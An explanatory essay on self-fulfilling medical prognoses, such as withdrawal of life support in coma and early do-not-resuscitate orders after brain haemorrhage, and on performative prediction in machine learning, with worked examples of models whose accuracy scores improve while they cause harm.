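# Self-fulfilling medical prognosis as evidence about influential AI predictors

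## Predictions that help bring about what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that makes its own outcome more likely because people act on it. Some of the clearest cases come from intensive care. Doctors who expect a patient to die, or never to wake, may stop or limit treatment. The patient then dies, and the forecast appears to have been right. Banks, police forces and governments also act on forecasts, increasingly ones made by AI systems, so the hospital cases are somewhat relevant to them too.

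*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional patient, Hans, whose heart stops when he is 62. A team restarts it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he remains in a coma. Over the next few days his doctors run the best tests they have, and the results point to severe brain damage. They expect that if he ever regains consciousness, it will be only partial, and his quality of life will be extremely poor. His doctors and family agree on withdrawal of life support (stopping treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, without which the doctors expect the patient to die), and Hans dies.

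Mertens and her co-authors think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but they worry about what anyone can learn from it. Even if the tests were wrong and Hans would have recovered with more time on the ventilator, he dies, and his hospital record looks exactly the same as if the tests had been right. By contrast, when a patient's tests look good, his doctors keep treating him, and if he fails to recover, they find out that they were too hopeful. They never find out in this way that they were too pessimistic.

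The missing information is the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same patient under the action not taken. Less obviously, the forecast "Hans will probably die" is also incomplete unless it specifies the treatment policy, the written or habitual rule for which patients get which treatment. It could mean that he will probably die even with full intensive care, or that he will probably die in a hospital where doctors usually withdraw life support from patients like him. A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs the first probability, but a hospital's own records tend to contain data on the second.

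We can call Hans's doctors an influential predictor, meaning a person, score or AI system whose forecast changes an action that helps decide the outcome. A prediction can also be self-defeating, which means that it makes its own outcome less likely because people act on it. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that this is the purpose of most medical tests. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises her risk of breast cancer, may have a double mastectomy to remove nearly all the tissue where the cancer could start. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a discharged patient will be back within weeks, and a high score brings extra follow-up care, which can prevent the return. The other estimates the risk of death, and a high score can lead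 a team to give up life-saving treatment. The models' effects differ because staff respond to a high score with more care in the first case and less in the second.

### From a bank run to machine learning

Robert Merton, the American sociologist who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He contrasted this with astronomers' forecasts of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. On his definition, the belief must be false at first and lead to behaviour that makes it come true. He warned that this produces a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right all along. He mentioned the opposite case, the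 "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Merton's main interest was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many other jobs, thousands of those workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, and where Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. He was comparing places where people acted on the belief with places where they had stopped.

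*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces a version of this problem in economics to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If every forecast between 0 and 1 leads, once published, to an outcome between 0 and 1, and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces. Such a forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is correct once it has been announced and acted on. There may be several. Merton's bank has two, because depositors leave their money in if they expect the bank to survive and take it out if they expect it to fail. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy gives no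 reason to prefer one over the other.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question into machine learning and gave the name in the title to forecasting that changes its own target. Their opening example is a bank that rates a borrower as risky, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed population. Perdomo and his colleagues let the population depend on the model in use, and then asked what a good model would be.

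They illustrate the answer with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the score that a model gives it. Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to see. Let the true chance of the outcome be

chance = 0.70 + 0.2 × (score − 0.50)

If the score had no influence, the chance would be 70%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance to 74%, so the forecast looks slightly low. Retraining on the new data produces a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%. With further retraining, the process settles at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use has produced. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong with it, although its influence accounts for 5 of the 75 percentage points.

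A stable prediction also need not have the lowest possible error. In this example, a developer who wanted the smallest average squared error would announce about 83% and raise the true chance to about 77%, because outcomes are easier to predict when their chance is further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning".

### What makes a prediction self-fulfilling

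Merton's definition fits Hans badly, because nobody knows that his forecast was false. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, drop the requirement that the prediction be false. Their short definition requires only that the predicted outcome came about because of the way someone used the prediction. Their longer definition has three conditions: someone finds the prediction credible enough to use, the thing predicted is sensitive to that use, and the predicted outcome comes about through that sensitivity.

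King and Mertens then separate two kinds of case. A *transformative* prophecy changes the outcome, as when Hans would have recovered but instead dies. An *operative* prophecy brings about an outcome that would have happened anyway, as when Hans would have died next week on the ventilator but instead dies today without it. They compare this to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have, where the bonfire is still the cause. This wording works well for a single patient, but the statistical wording at the start is more practical for groups, since researchers can sometimes estimate whether acting on a forecast raised the death rate even when they cannot tell which deaths it affected.

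Sources disagree about how much self-deception the concept requires. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved fail to see how their own belief produced the result. Hans's doctors know that he will die when they switch off the ventilator, so on a strict reading his case might not qualify. King and Mertens discuss almost the same case and count it as self-fulfilling. They add that doctors can still go wrong afterwards if a run of such deaths makes them more confident in the test, because those deaths carry no information about the test. This later mistake seems to me close to what Biggs has in mind, which would make the two positions more similar than they look.

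King and Mertens use a story about two police captains to show how such a mistake survives. Both captains receive forecasts of crime hotspots from the same software, but an unnoticed bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. The extra officers record extra crime, and after a month the software looks reliable. The other captain rotates her officers through the hotspots without changing how heavily they patrol any area. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and starts to ask what is wrong. Only she could discover that the forecasts were bad, because her response did not affect the crime figures.

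The first captain may now trust the software more and use it more widely, which King and Mertens call a credibility feedback loop. If the developers also feed her crime figures into the next version, the forecasts shift too, in an outcome feedback loop. Mertens and colleagues describe the hospital equivalent, in which engineers train a new prognostic model on patients who died after withdrawal and the model reproduces the older tests' predictions. They also suspect that doctors drift towards pessimism, because they see the distress when a patient survives severely impaired after an overly hopeful forecast, but never see the recoveries that overly gloomy forecasts prevented. They base this on the doctors' incentives and do not measure the drift.

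### Wrong, causal and harmful

Separate evidence is needed to show that a forecast was self-fulfilling, that it was wrong, and that it caused the death of someone who should have lived. It is easy to infer the second and third claims from the first without that evidence.

Suppose that 100 patients share the same signs, and that 90 of them would die even with full treatment. Their doctors correctly forecast a 90% risk of death, then withdraw life support from everyone, and all 100 die. The forecast contributed to every death, because the decision to withdraw life support rested on it. It changed when 90 of the patients died and led to the deaths of ten who would have survived, though nobody can tell which ten. The hospital's records show a death rate of 100%, so a doctor who checked the forecast against them would conclude that 90% had been too optimistic.

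A forecast can also be wrong without affecting the outcome. For example, a doctor may predict that a patient will die, but the family insists on continuing treatment, the doctor agrees, and the patient survives and goes home. This is an ordinary error that everyone can see.

Whether withdrawal harmed the patients is a separate question, which depends on what survival would have been worth to them. If the ten would have gone home to their families, they lost a great deal. If some would have survived in a condition they had always said they would refuse, it is much less clear that withdrawal harmed them. Coma researchers count both death and a lasting vegetative state as a "poor outcome", so a patient who would have lived on without awareness but dies after withdrawal has a poor outcome either way, even though the forecast changed whether he lived.

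Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors who act on the best available evidence may do nothing wrong, even when their decision harms a patient who would otherwise have recovered. They object when doctors don't acknowledge that their own decision determined an outcome that had been uncertain.

### How researchers score a forecast

Three measures of accuracy recur in the medical literature. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines it to mean that events given a probability of 30% should happen 30% of the time. The false positive rate here is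 the share of patients with a good outcome for whom a test had predicted a poor one.

All of these measures compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, which include deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment. The false positive rate is especially vulnerable to distortion. If a patient would have recovered but treatment was stopped because of the test, that patient is not counted among those with good outcomes, and the test's error goes uncounted. Mertens and colleagues therefore advise researchers to be hesitant about stating a precise false positive rate wherever withdrawal has made forecasts self-fulfilling. Discrimination and calibration can also mislead, though explaining why takes some formal work.

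### Why hospitals are a good place to look

Merton also mentioned wars that happen partly because both sides think them inevitable. This is plausible but very hard to check, since each war happens once and no one can rerun it with different expectations. Hospitals offer better evidence because thousands of patients arrive with much the same injury and test results. Doctors often write down the forecast, or the signs on which it rests, before the outcome is known. Death also leaves little room for interpretation, whereas a teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark her essays generously.

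The most direct test would be to continue treatment for every patient with a poor prognosis and see who recovers. Mertens and colleagues explain that doctors mostly cannot do this because it would mean keeping people alive, for research, in a condition that they and their families wanted to avoid.

Researchers can test these forecasts by comparing hospitals and countries that differ in when they withdraw life support. Some withdraw it early and often, others seldom or never, so patients with the same signs are treated differently. A hospital that keeps treating can discover that a forecast was wrong. Mertens and colleagues recommend working with such hospitals, but caution that where withdrawal is rare, intensive care may also be poorer, resources scarcer and resuscitation less vigorous. Any of these could kill patients whom a better-equipped hospital would have saved.

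## How a harmful model can keep a good accuracy score

Two examples, with invented patients and percentages, show how far a forecast can improve its accuracy score by changing the outcomes.

### A coma test with no recorded errors

Suppose doctors are treating 100 comatose patients, and a test predicts a poor outcome for 40 of them. If treatment continued, 10 of those 40 would recover, and so would 30 of the other 60.

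If the doctors keep treating everyone, 40 patients recover, including 10 who the test predicted would not. The false positive rate is 10/40, or 25%. Few doctors would stop a ventilator based on such a test.

Now suppose the doctors trust the test and withdraw life support from all 40 marked patients. All 40 die, including the 10 who would have recovered. Only 30 patients now have a good outcome, and the test had marked none of them, so the measured false positive rate is 0/30.

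| | Everyone treated | Life support withdrawn from the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, recover | 10 | 0 |
| Marked, poor outcome | 30 | 40 |
| Not marked, recover | 30 | 30 |
| Not marked, poor outcome | 30 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 0/30 = 0% |

A larger study would not fix this. The usual 95% confidence interval for 0 errors in 30 patients runs from 0% to about 12%, which already excludes the true rate of 25%. With 300 patients and still no errors, the interval would shrink to between 0% and about 1%, making the researchers more confident in a wrong estimate.

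The quality of the test makes no difference to this result. If a nurse picked the 40 patients by drawing lots, she would on average pick 16 of the 40 who could recover, so her true false positive rate would be 40%. If the doctors then withdrew life support from everyone she picked, only the other 24 would recover, and her measured rate would also be 0% because she had picked none of them.

Real hospitals rarely withdraw life support from every marked patient. Suppose they withdraw it from 32 of the 40, chosen regardless of their chances of recovery. Two of the remaining eight recover, and the measured rate is 2/32, or about 6%. Researchers could calculate the true rate if those eight were typical of all 40, but they probably aren't, because families and doctors may continue treatment longest for patients who are young or show some hopeful sign.

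### A cancer model that improves as patients die

The second example uses a scenario from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage disease, and experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only those who are likely to live longest, believing that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get lower forecasts and no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

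Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. In the slow group, 60 survive whether or not they get radiotherapy. In the fast group, 50 survive if everyone gets it and 25 if no one does.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 survive, 40 die | 50 survive, 50 die | 110/200 = 55% |
| Only slow tumours treated | 60 survive, 40 die | 25 survive, 75 die | 85/200 = 42.5% |

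The new policy costs 25 lives. To see its effect on discrimination, we need the AUC. For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who were in the high-forecast group, and the share of deaths that were in the low-forecast group. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this in the appendix to a 2023 preprint of their paper.) That gives:

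AUC before = ½ × (60/110 + 50/90) = ½ × (0.545 + 0.556) ≈ 0.55

AUC after = ½ × (60/85 + 75/115) = ½ × (0.706 + 0.652) ≈ 0.68

The unchanged model ranks patients better because all 25 extra deaths fell in the group it had already ranked lower. The same formula gives the coma test an AUC of about 0.63 if doctors treat everyone and 0.79 if they withdraw life support from the marked patients.

The centre would have done better to stop radiotherapy for the slow group, where it had no effect on survival. Overall survival would have stayed at 55% and the AUC at 0.55, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. A manager who chose between the two policies by their AUC would choose the one with 25 more deaths.

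Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't report a real cancer centre doing this with radiotherapy, but reserving treatment for patients with a good outlook is ordinary practice. They mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, because they expect treatment to be futile. But a survival forecast alone doesn't show whether treatment would be futile, because that depends on the treatment's effect.

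### Reading harm from a change in AUC

Van Amsterdam and his colleagues investigated when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once a hospital acts on it. This is a narrower, statistical version of the idea in Hans's case. One odd consequence is that a model that changes nothing counts as self-fulfilling, since its AUC stays the same. They call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier treatment policy.

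Their main result assumes a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the hospital adopts the model, it treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and these patients make up one of the two feature groups. The mix of patients stays the same.

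In this setting, the model changes the treatment of exactly one group. If the AUC rises, the two groups' outcomes have moved apart, and if it falls, they have moved closer together. Someone who also knows which group changed treatment can work out whether that group is now doing better or worse. The paper sets out the eight possible cases, which fit into four rows:

| What the model predicts, and who gets treatment | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
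|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre in the first row used to treat everyone. It now treats only patients with good forecasts, and the AUC has gone up. The slow group's treatment did not change, so the AUC must have risen because the fast group is doing worse.

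The last row uses the same numbers but starts from the opposite policy. Suppose nobody had been receiving radiotherapy, and the centre then used a model that predicts the risk of death to select the fast group for it. Survival would rise from 42.5% to 55%, and the AUC would fall from 0.68 to 0.55. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then switch it off even though it was saving lives. This is a real risk for alerts that prompt staff to prevent the event they predict.

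The paper also proves a more general result about the first two rows. If the treatment helps both groups, giving it only to patients with good forecasts never lowers the AUC, whether the model was accurate or nearly useless to begin with. So if a hospital has been giving everyone a treatment that helps everyone, and then restricts it to patients with good forecasts, the patients who lose it will be worse off while the AUC stays the same or rises. Good results in earlier validation studies, including studies at other hospitals, don't rule this out.

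To check whether this needs extreme assumptions, van Amsterdam and his colleagues simulated many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. They found harmful self-fulfilling models with fairly ordinary treatment effects, including some where the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The pattern is easy to produce in simulation, but we need data from real scores, such as those for brain haemorrhage, to know how often it occurs in hospitals.

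"Harmful" here also refers only to the outcome that the model predicts. Six-month survival does not measure the side effects of radiotherapy, and a patient might reasonably accept a lower chance of survival to avoid them. Similarly, if ventilators are scarce and one that a patient gives up saves another patient, comparing one group's outcomes before and after the change will miss that benefit.

The authors offer the table for checking afterwards whether a hospital may have done harm by using a model without proper evaluation. They don't recommend using it to approve new models.

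### Calibration raises an alarm

In the cancer example, calibration reveals the problem better than discrimination does, at least at first. The centre built its model on patients who had all received radiotherapy, so its forecasts match those patients' survival rates of 60% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones. Once the centre acts on the model, survival stays at 60% in the slow group but falls to 25% in the fast group, against a forecast of 50%. Anyone who compares forecasts with outcomes will notice a gap that large.

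Van Amsterdam and his colleagues prove that, in their setting, something like this must happen whenever a model changes outcomes. For each group,

change in outcome rate = (change in share treated) × (effect of treatment)

In the fast group, the share treated fell from 1 to 0. Treatment had added 25 percentage points to survival, so survival changed by −1 × 25 = −25 points. In the slow group, both factors are zero, so survival did not change.

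A model that was calibrated on the old data forecasts the old outcome rate. If it is still calibrated after the hospital starts using it, the new rate must equal the old one in both groups. So in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. The authors conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

I think "useless" is a bit too strong. If the centre had used its model to spare the slow group from radiotherapy, survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided side effects. The theorem shows that such a model did not change the outcome it predicts.

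The theorem also seems to clash with a reassuring result about calibration. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews a proof that acting on a calibrated model is in expectation no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The proof measures this by net benefit, a score that goes up for treating patients who have the outcome and down for treating those who don't. Net benefit works well when the outcome is a condition the patient already has, like a cancer that a biopsy would find, but badly when the treatment itself determines the outcome, because the score leaves out what would have happened to the same patient under the other option. The 2026 paper adds that a model can do no worse than either default overall and still harm subgroups, and that researchers can rarely establish the calibration that the proof requires.

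### Retraining silences the alarm

The usual response to a miscalibrated model is to retrain it on recent data. In the cancer example, the staff might assume that patients with fast tumours have become sicker since the researchers built the model. After they retrain it, the model forecasts 60% survival for patients with slow tumours and 25% for those with fast ones.

If the centre treats patients whose forecast is above, say, 55%, the same people get radiotherapy as before. Survival is again 60% and 25%, and this time the forecasts match these rates.

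| | Forecast (slow / fast) | Actual survival (slow / fast) | AUC | Extra deaths per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model guides treatment | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Original model in use | 60% / 50% | 60% / 25% | 0.68 | 25 |
| Retrained model in use | 60% / 25% | 60% / 25% | 0.68 | 25 |

The retrained model looks better than the original. It is perfectly calibrated, its AUC is higher, and its average squared error is 0.214, compared with 0.245 for the original model on the original data. But of every 200 patients, 25 still die who would have lived under the old policy. A doctor who felt uneasy about refusing radiotherapy to someone with a 50% chance of survival may also feel more comfortable refusing it to someone with a 25% chance.

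This doesn't contradict the theorem. The retrained model learned from patients whom the centre was already treating under the harmful policy. It is calibrated before and after its own deployment because it leaves that policy in place. To find the harm, someone would have to check the records from before the first model, when half of the patients with fast tumours survived.

The problem extends beyond examples with two groups. Perdomo proves that there are efficient ways to find a self-consistent predictor, however forecasts influence outcomes. The predictor can be calibrated within many subgroups at once, so an auditor who checked men and women, or young and old, separately would find no calibration error. He also shows that such a predictor can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event happens half the time when the forecast is 50%, always when it is higher, and never when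 it is lower. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, but she could have been right every time by announcing 0% or 100%.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model. They mostly consider the opposite kind of response, where a high risk score brings more care. In one of their examples, a drug raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. The first model's scores reflect this, so doctors take patients off the drug and admissions fall. A second model, trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, underestimates the drug's danger. If it replaces the first model, doctors may start prescribing the drug again.

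Under their assumptions, repeated retraining makes the scores either settle at a self-consistent value or swing between two values forever. In their formula for a patient whose risk is very sensitive to small changes in treatment, a first score of 50% is followed by scores of about 4%, 43%, 6% and 39%. A high score leads doctors to intervene, which lowers the patient's risk, so the retrained model gives a low score. Doctors then intervene less, and the risk rises again.

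Even when a score settles and is accurate, it may not be the best one to act on. In one example, the settled score leaves an average risk of 42.8%. A cruder score that directs all of the effort to the higher-risk patients leaves a slightly lower average risk, 42.3%, for the same total cost.

Their simulations also show how retraining can mislead developers about which model is better. They compared a crude first model, which gave every patient one of two scores, with a more flexible second model. With no interventions, the average error was 0.124 for the first and 0.056 for the second. But when doctors were already acting on the first model's scores, the second model's error rose to 0.197. A hospital that compared the models' errors when it switched would wrongly conclude that the second model was less accurate.

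When a poor forecast leads to less care, as in the cancer example, the forecasts move in one direction until they match the outcomes, rather than swinging back and forth. The same happened with the biased coin. This makes the self-fulfilling case harder to catch, because someone would ask why a score jumped from 50% to 4% and back.

The lost information also becomes harder to recover over time. After the change, no patient with a fast tumour gets radiotherapy, so the new records can't show whether it works for them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. This excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, and their survival may worsen as a result. If ECMO then improves enough to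 help them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it.

Similar loops can preserve old inequalities. If a group of patients has received worse care, an accurate model will forecast worse outcomes for them. Van Amsterdam and his colleagues point out that if doctors withhold effective treatment because of the forecast, they continue the poor care that produced it. Fybish and Susnjak add that later models will learn from those outcomes too, which entrenches the bias.

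*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI systems that learn from the results of their own decisions should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This would help only partly in the cancer example. Suppose the developers pool equal numbers of old and new patients and give the new ones half weight. The forecast for fast tumours would be (50% + ½ × 25%) / 1½, or about 42%. This is still below the threshold, and it doesn't describe survival either with or without radiotherapy. Ignoring the new outcomes entirely would restore the 50% forecast, but that is also below the threshold, so the centre would still refuse treatment to the fast group. The developers would need to predict survival separately with and without radiotherapy.

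Regulators have nevertheless relied on accuracy checks and updates. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update medical AI after approval, provided they monitored its performance. Liley and colleagues said this approach could be seriously flawed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise a similar objection to the agency's later principles and to a paper from the European Medicines Agency, because both seem to focus mainly on monitoring predictive performance. Under such a procedure, the cancer centre would detect the miscalibration, retrain the model and pass the next check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes, and ideally to run an impact trial, a randomised study that compares outcomes with and without the model.

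### How far the theory reaches

The proofs in van Amsterdam's paper assume a single yes-or-no feature. With only two groups, each has its own forecast, so any change in a group's outcomes makes its forecast miscalibrated. With more features, patients who respond differently to treatment can share a forecast. Suppose that radiotherapy had raised survival from 40% to 50% in half of the fast group and lowered it from 60% to 50% in the other half. If the centre stopped treating them all, survival would fall to 40% in the first half and rise to 60% in the second. The average would still be 50%, so the model would look calibrated despite the harm to the first half.

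The assumption that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one is even less realistic. Doctors judged who was likely to die long before they had scores to consult. Suppose the cancer centre had already been refusing radiotherapy to 80% of patients with fast tumours. Survival in that group would have been 30%, and a model trained on those records would forecast the same. If the centre then refused the remaining 20%, survival would fall to 25%. The gap between forecast and actual survival would be 5 points instead of 25, which in 100 patients is about the size of ordinary chance variation. Most of the harm would already be in the training data, and the first version of the model would look almost as well calibrated as the retrained one did above.

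Doctors also don't follow thresholds mechanically. They may overrule a score or give it more weight for some patients than for others. When they do, more than one group's treatment changes at once, and the table of AUC changes is no longer reliable. Van Amsterdam and his colleagues leave continuous features, varied earlier policies and looser decision rules to future work.

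## Brain haemorrhage and early do-not-resuscitate orders

An intracerebral haemorrhage is a stroke in which a blood vessel bursts and bleeds into brain tissue. Hemphill (2007), in *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect*, reported that about 40% of patients died within 30 days and about a fifth of survivors were independent after a year. Doctors then had no treatment of proven benefit, and care ranged from very aggressive to what he called nihilistic. Many patients arrive drowsy or comatose and can't speak for themselves, so an early forecast can determine how hard the hospital tries to save them.

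The most common forecasting tool is the ICH Score, named after the condition's initials. Hemphill, Bonovich and colleagues (2001), in *The ICH score*, derived it from the records of patients at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1997 and 1998. A doctor adds up points for five things that are known soon after the patient arrives:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale (3 is deep coma, 15 is fully alert) | 3–4: 2 points; 5–12: 1 point; 13–15: 0 |
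| Volume of the bleed is 30 cm³ or more | 1 |
| Blood has entered the brain's fluid-filled ventricles | 1 |
| The bleed began in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 |
| Patient is 80 or older | 1 |

The predicted chance of dying within 30 days is 0% for a total of zero points, 13% for one, 26% for two, 72% for three, 97% for four and 100% for five. For example, a 79-year-old woman with a coma score of 8, a 40 cm³ bleed and blood in the ventricles has three points, so her predicted risk is 72%. If she were 80, she would have four points and a predicted risk of 97%.

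These percentages are the death rates of the original San Francisco patients, and some come from very few people. All six patients with a score of five died, which is compatible with a true death rate from about 54% to 100%. The score also doesn't account for whether doctors limited a patient's treatment. The 97% is therefore a forecast under one hospital's treatment policy in the late 1990s, and the risk with full treatment may be different.

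*Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker et al., 2001), published the same year, reported on 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Doctors had withdrawn medical support from 23 of the 30 who died. The researchers built a statistical model to predict outcomes from the patients' condition and scans. When they added withdrawal of support as a variable, the other variables no longer had any predictive value. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important factor in the outcome.

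This is weaker evidence than it looks. Patients with severe brain injuries die when doctors withdraw support, so the new variable accounted for 23 deaths. That left seven deaths among the other 64 patients, too few to show whether the size of the bleed still mattered. Doctors also tend to withdraw support because the bleed is large and the coma deep. The same result could have appeared whether all 23 patients were certain to die anyway or many of them could have recovered.

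Becker and her colleagues also gave their hospital's neurologists and neurosurgeons a written survey and presented cases to them. The doctors tended to be too pessimistic when they had only the information available on arrival. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) later described the doctors as generally seeing no hope of a good outcome for patients who had in fact done better than expected. Such cases show that doctors can be wrong about a patient who looks hopeless, but not how often they are wrong.

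### Errors that nearly cancelled out

In *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues (2010) tested how well the ICH Score and two similar models, the Cincinnati model and the ICH grading scale, predicted 30-day mortality in 487 patients. The patients came from a stroke surveillance project in Corpus Christi, Texas, and from the San Francisco university hospital, between 2000 and 2004. Doctors had written an early do-not-resuscitate order, an instruction not to attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops, for 35% of them. The researchers compared predicted and observed mortality for all patients together, then separately for those with and without an early order.

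| | All patients | Early order | No early order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 42.7% | 83.5% | 20.8% |
| ICH Score prediction | 39.9% | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| Cincinnati model prediction | 40.4% | 57.2% | 31.4% |
| ICH grading scale prediction | 53.9% | 77.8% | 41.1% |

In the first column, the ICH Score and the Cincinnati model look quite good, since both are within three percentage points of the observed rate. But the ICH Score was about 19 points too low for patients with an early order and 6 points too high for the rest. Weighted by the size of the two groups, these errors nearly cancel:

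0.35 × 18.7 − 0.65 × 5.8 ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The ICH Score predicted about 110 deaths among the roughly 170 patients with early orders, but about 142 died. Among the other 317, it predicted about 84 deaths, and about 66 died. The Cincinnati model made larger errors in both directions, but its prediction for all patients combined was still close. The ICH grading scale predicted too many deaths for all patients combined, and for those without an early order it predicted almost twice the observed death rate.

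A goodness-of-fit test, which can detect errors that an average hides, rejected all three models even before the researchers split the patients by early do-not-resuscitate order (p = 0.005 for the ICH Score). A careful auditor would therefore have had some warning, though the test alone would not have pointed to the orders. A family told "about 40%" would have heard a figure that did not fit either group. Zahuranec and colleagues concluded that ignoring the orders could give a false sense of accuracy, and advised caution in applying the models to individual patients.

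We can't estimate from the table how many people the orders killed. Suppose a doctor wrote an order for every patient who looked likely to die, then locked the orders in a drawer so that nobody's care changed. If she had noticed signs of danger that the scores leave out, patients with an order would still have died more often than predicted, and the others less often. The real difference in mortality probably reflects both this kind of judgement and the treatment that followed from it. We also shouldn't expect 20.8% mortality if every patient had full treatment, because doctors had already picked out many of the sickest.

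The orders formally concern only what happens when the heart stops, but they could still affect this many deaths if doctors also withhold other treatments. Hemphill wrote that doctors are more likely to do so for patients who have an order, and that the order is often the first step in a series of limits. He quotes a US presidential commission that insisted in 1983 that such an order should have no implications for any other treatment.

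### Hospitals that write more orders

Comparing whole hospitals can reduce the problem of doctors picking out the sickest patients. *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Hemphill, Newman and colleagues, 2004) used the records of 8,233 patients who entered 234 Californian hospitals through the emergency department in 1999 and 2000. The share of patients with an order in the first 24 hours ranged from 0% to 70% across hospitals. The researchers predicted how many orders each hospital would write given its mix of patients, and compared that with the number its doctors wrote.

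Patients in a hospital that used do-not-resuscitate orders 10% more often than another with a similar mix of patients had 13% higher odds of dying there. That would raise a 40% risk of death to about 43%. The hospitals with the highest adjusted use also put fewer patients on ventilators and performed fewer operations to open the skull or drain fluid, and their patients died or were discharged sooner. Hemphill thought a high rate of orders was a sign that the hospital treated all its haemorrhage patients less aggressively, not that orders for some patients were killing others.

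He considered whether doctors in these hospitals were simply better at predicting who would end up severely disabled, and were sparing those patients a bad life. He called this doubtful, although data on deaths in hospital can't settle it. The study also measured severity imperfectly. It adjusted for age, other illnesses and several hospital characteristics, but used mechanical ventilation as a stand-in for coma. If a hospital rarely ventilates comatose patients, they will look less sick in its records than they are. The estimate of expected deaths there would then be too low, which would exaggerate the effect of the hospital's approach.

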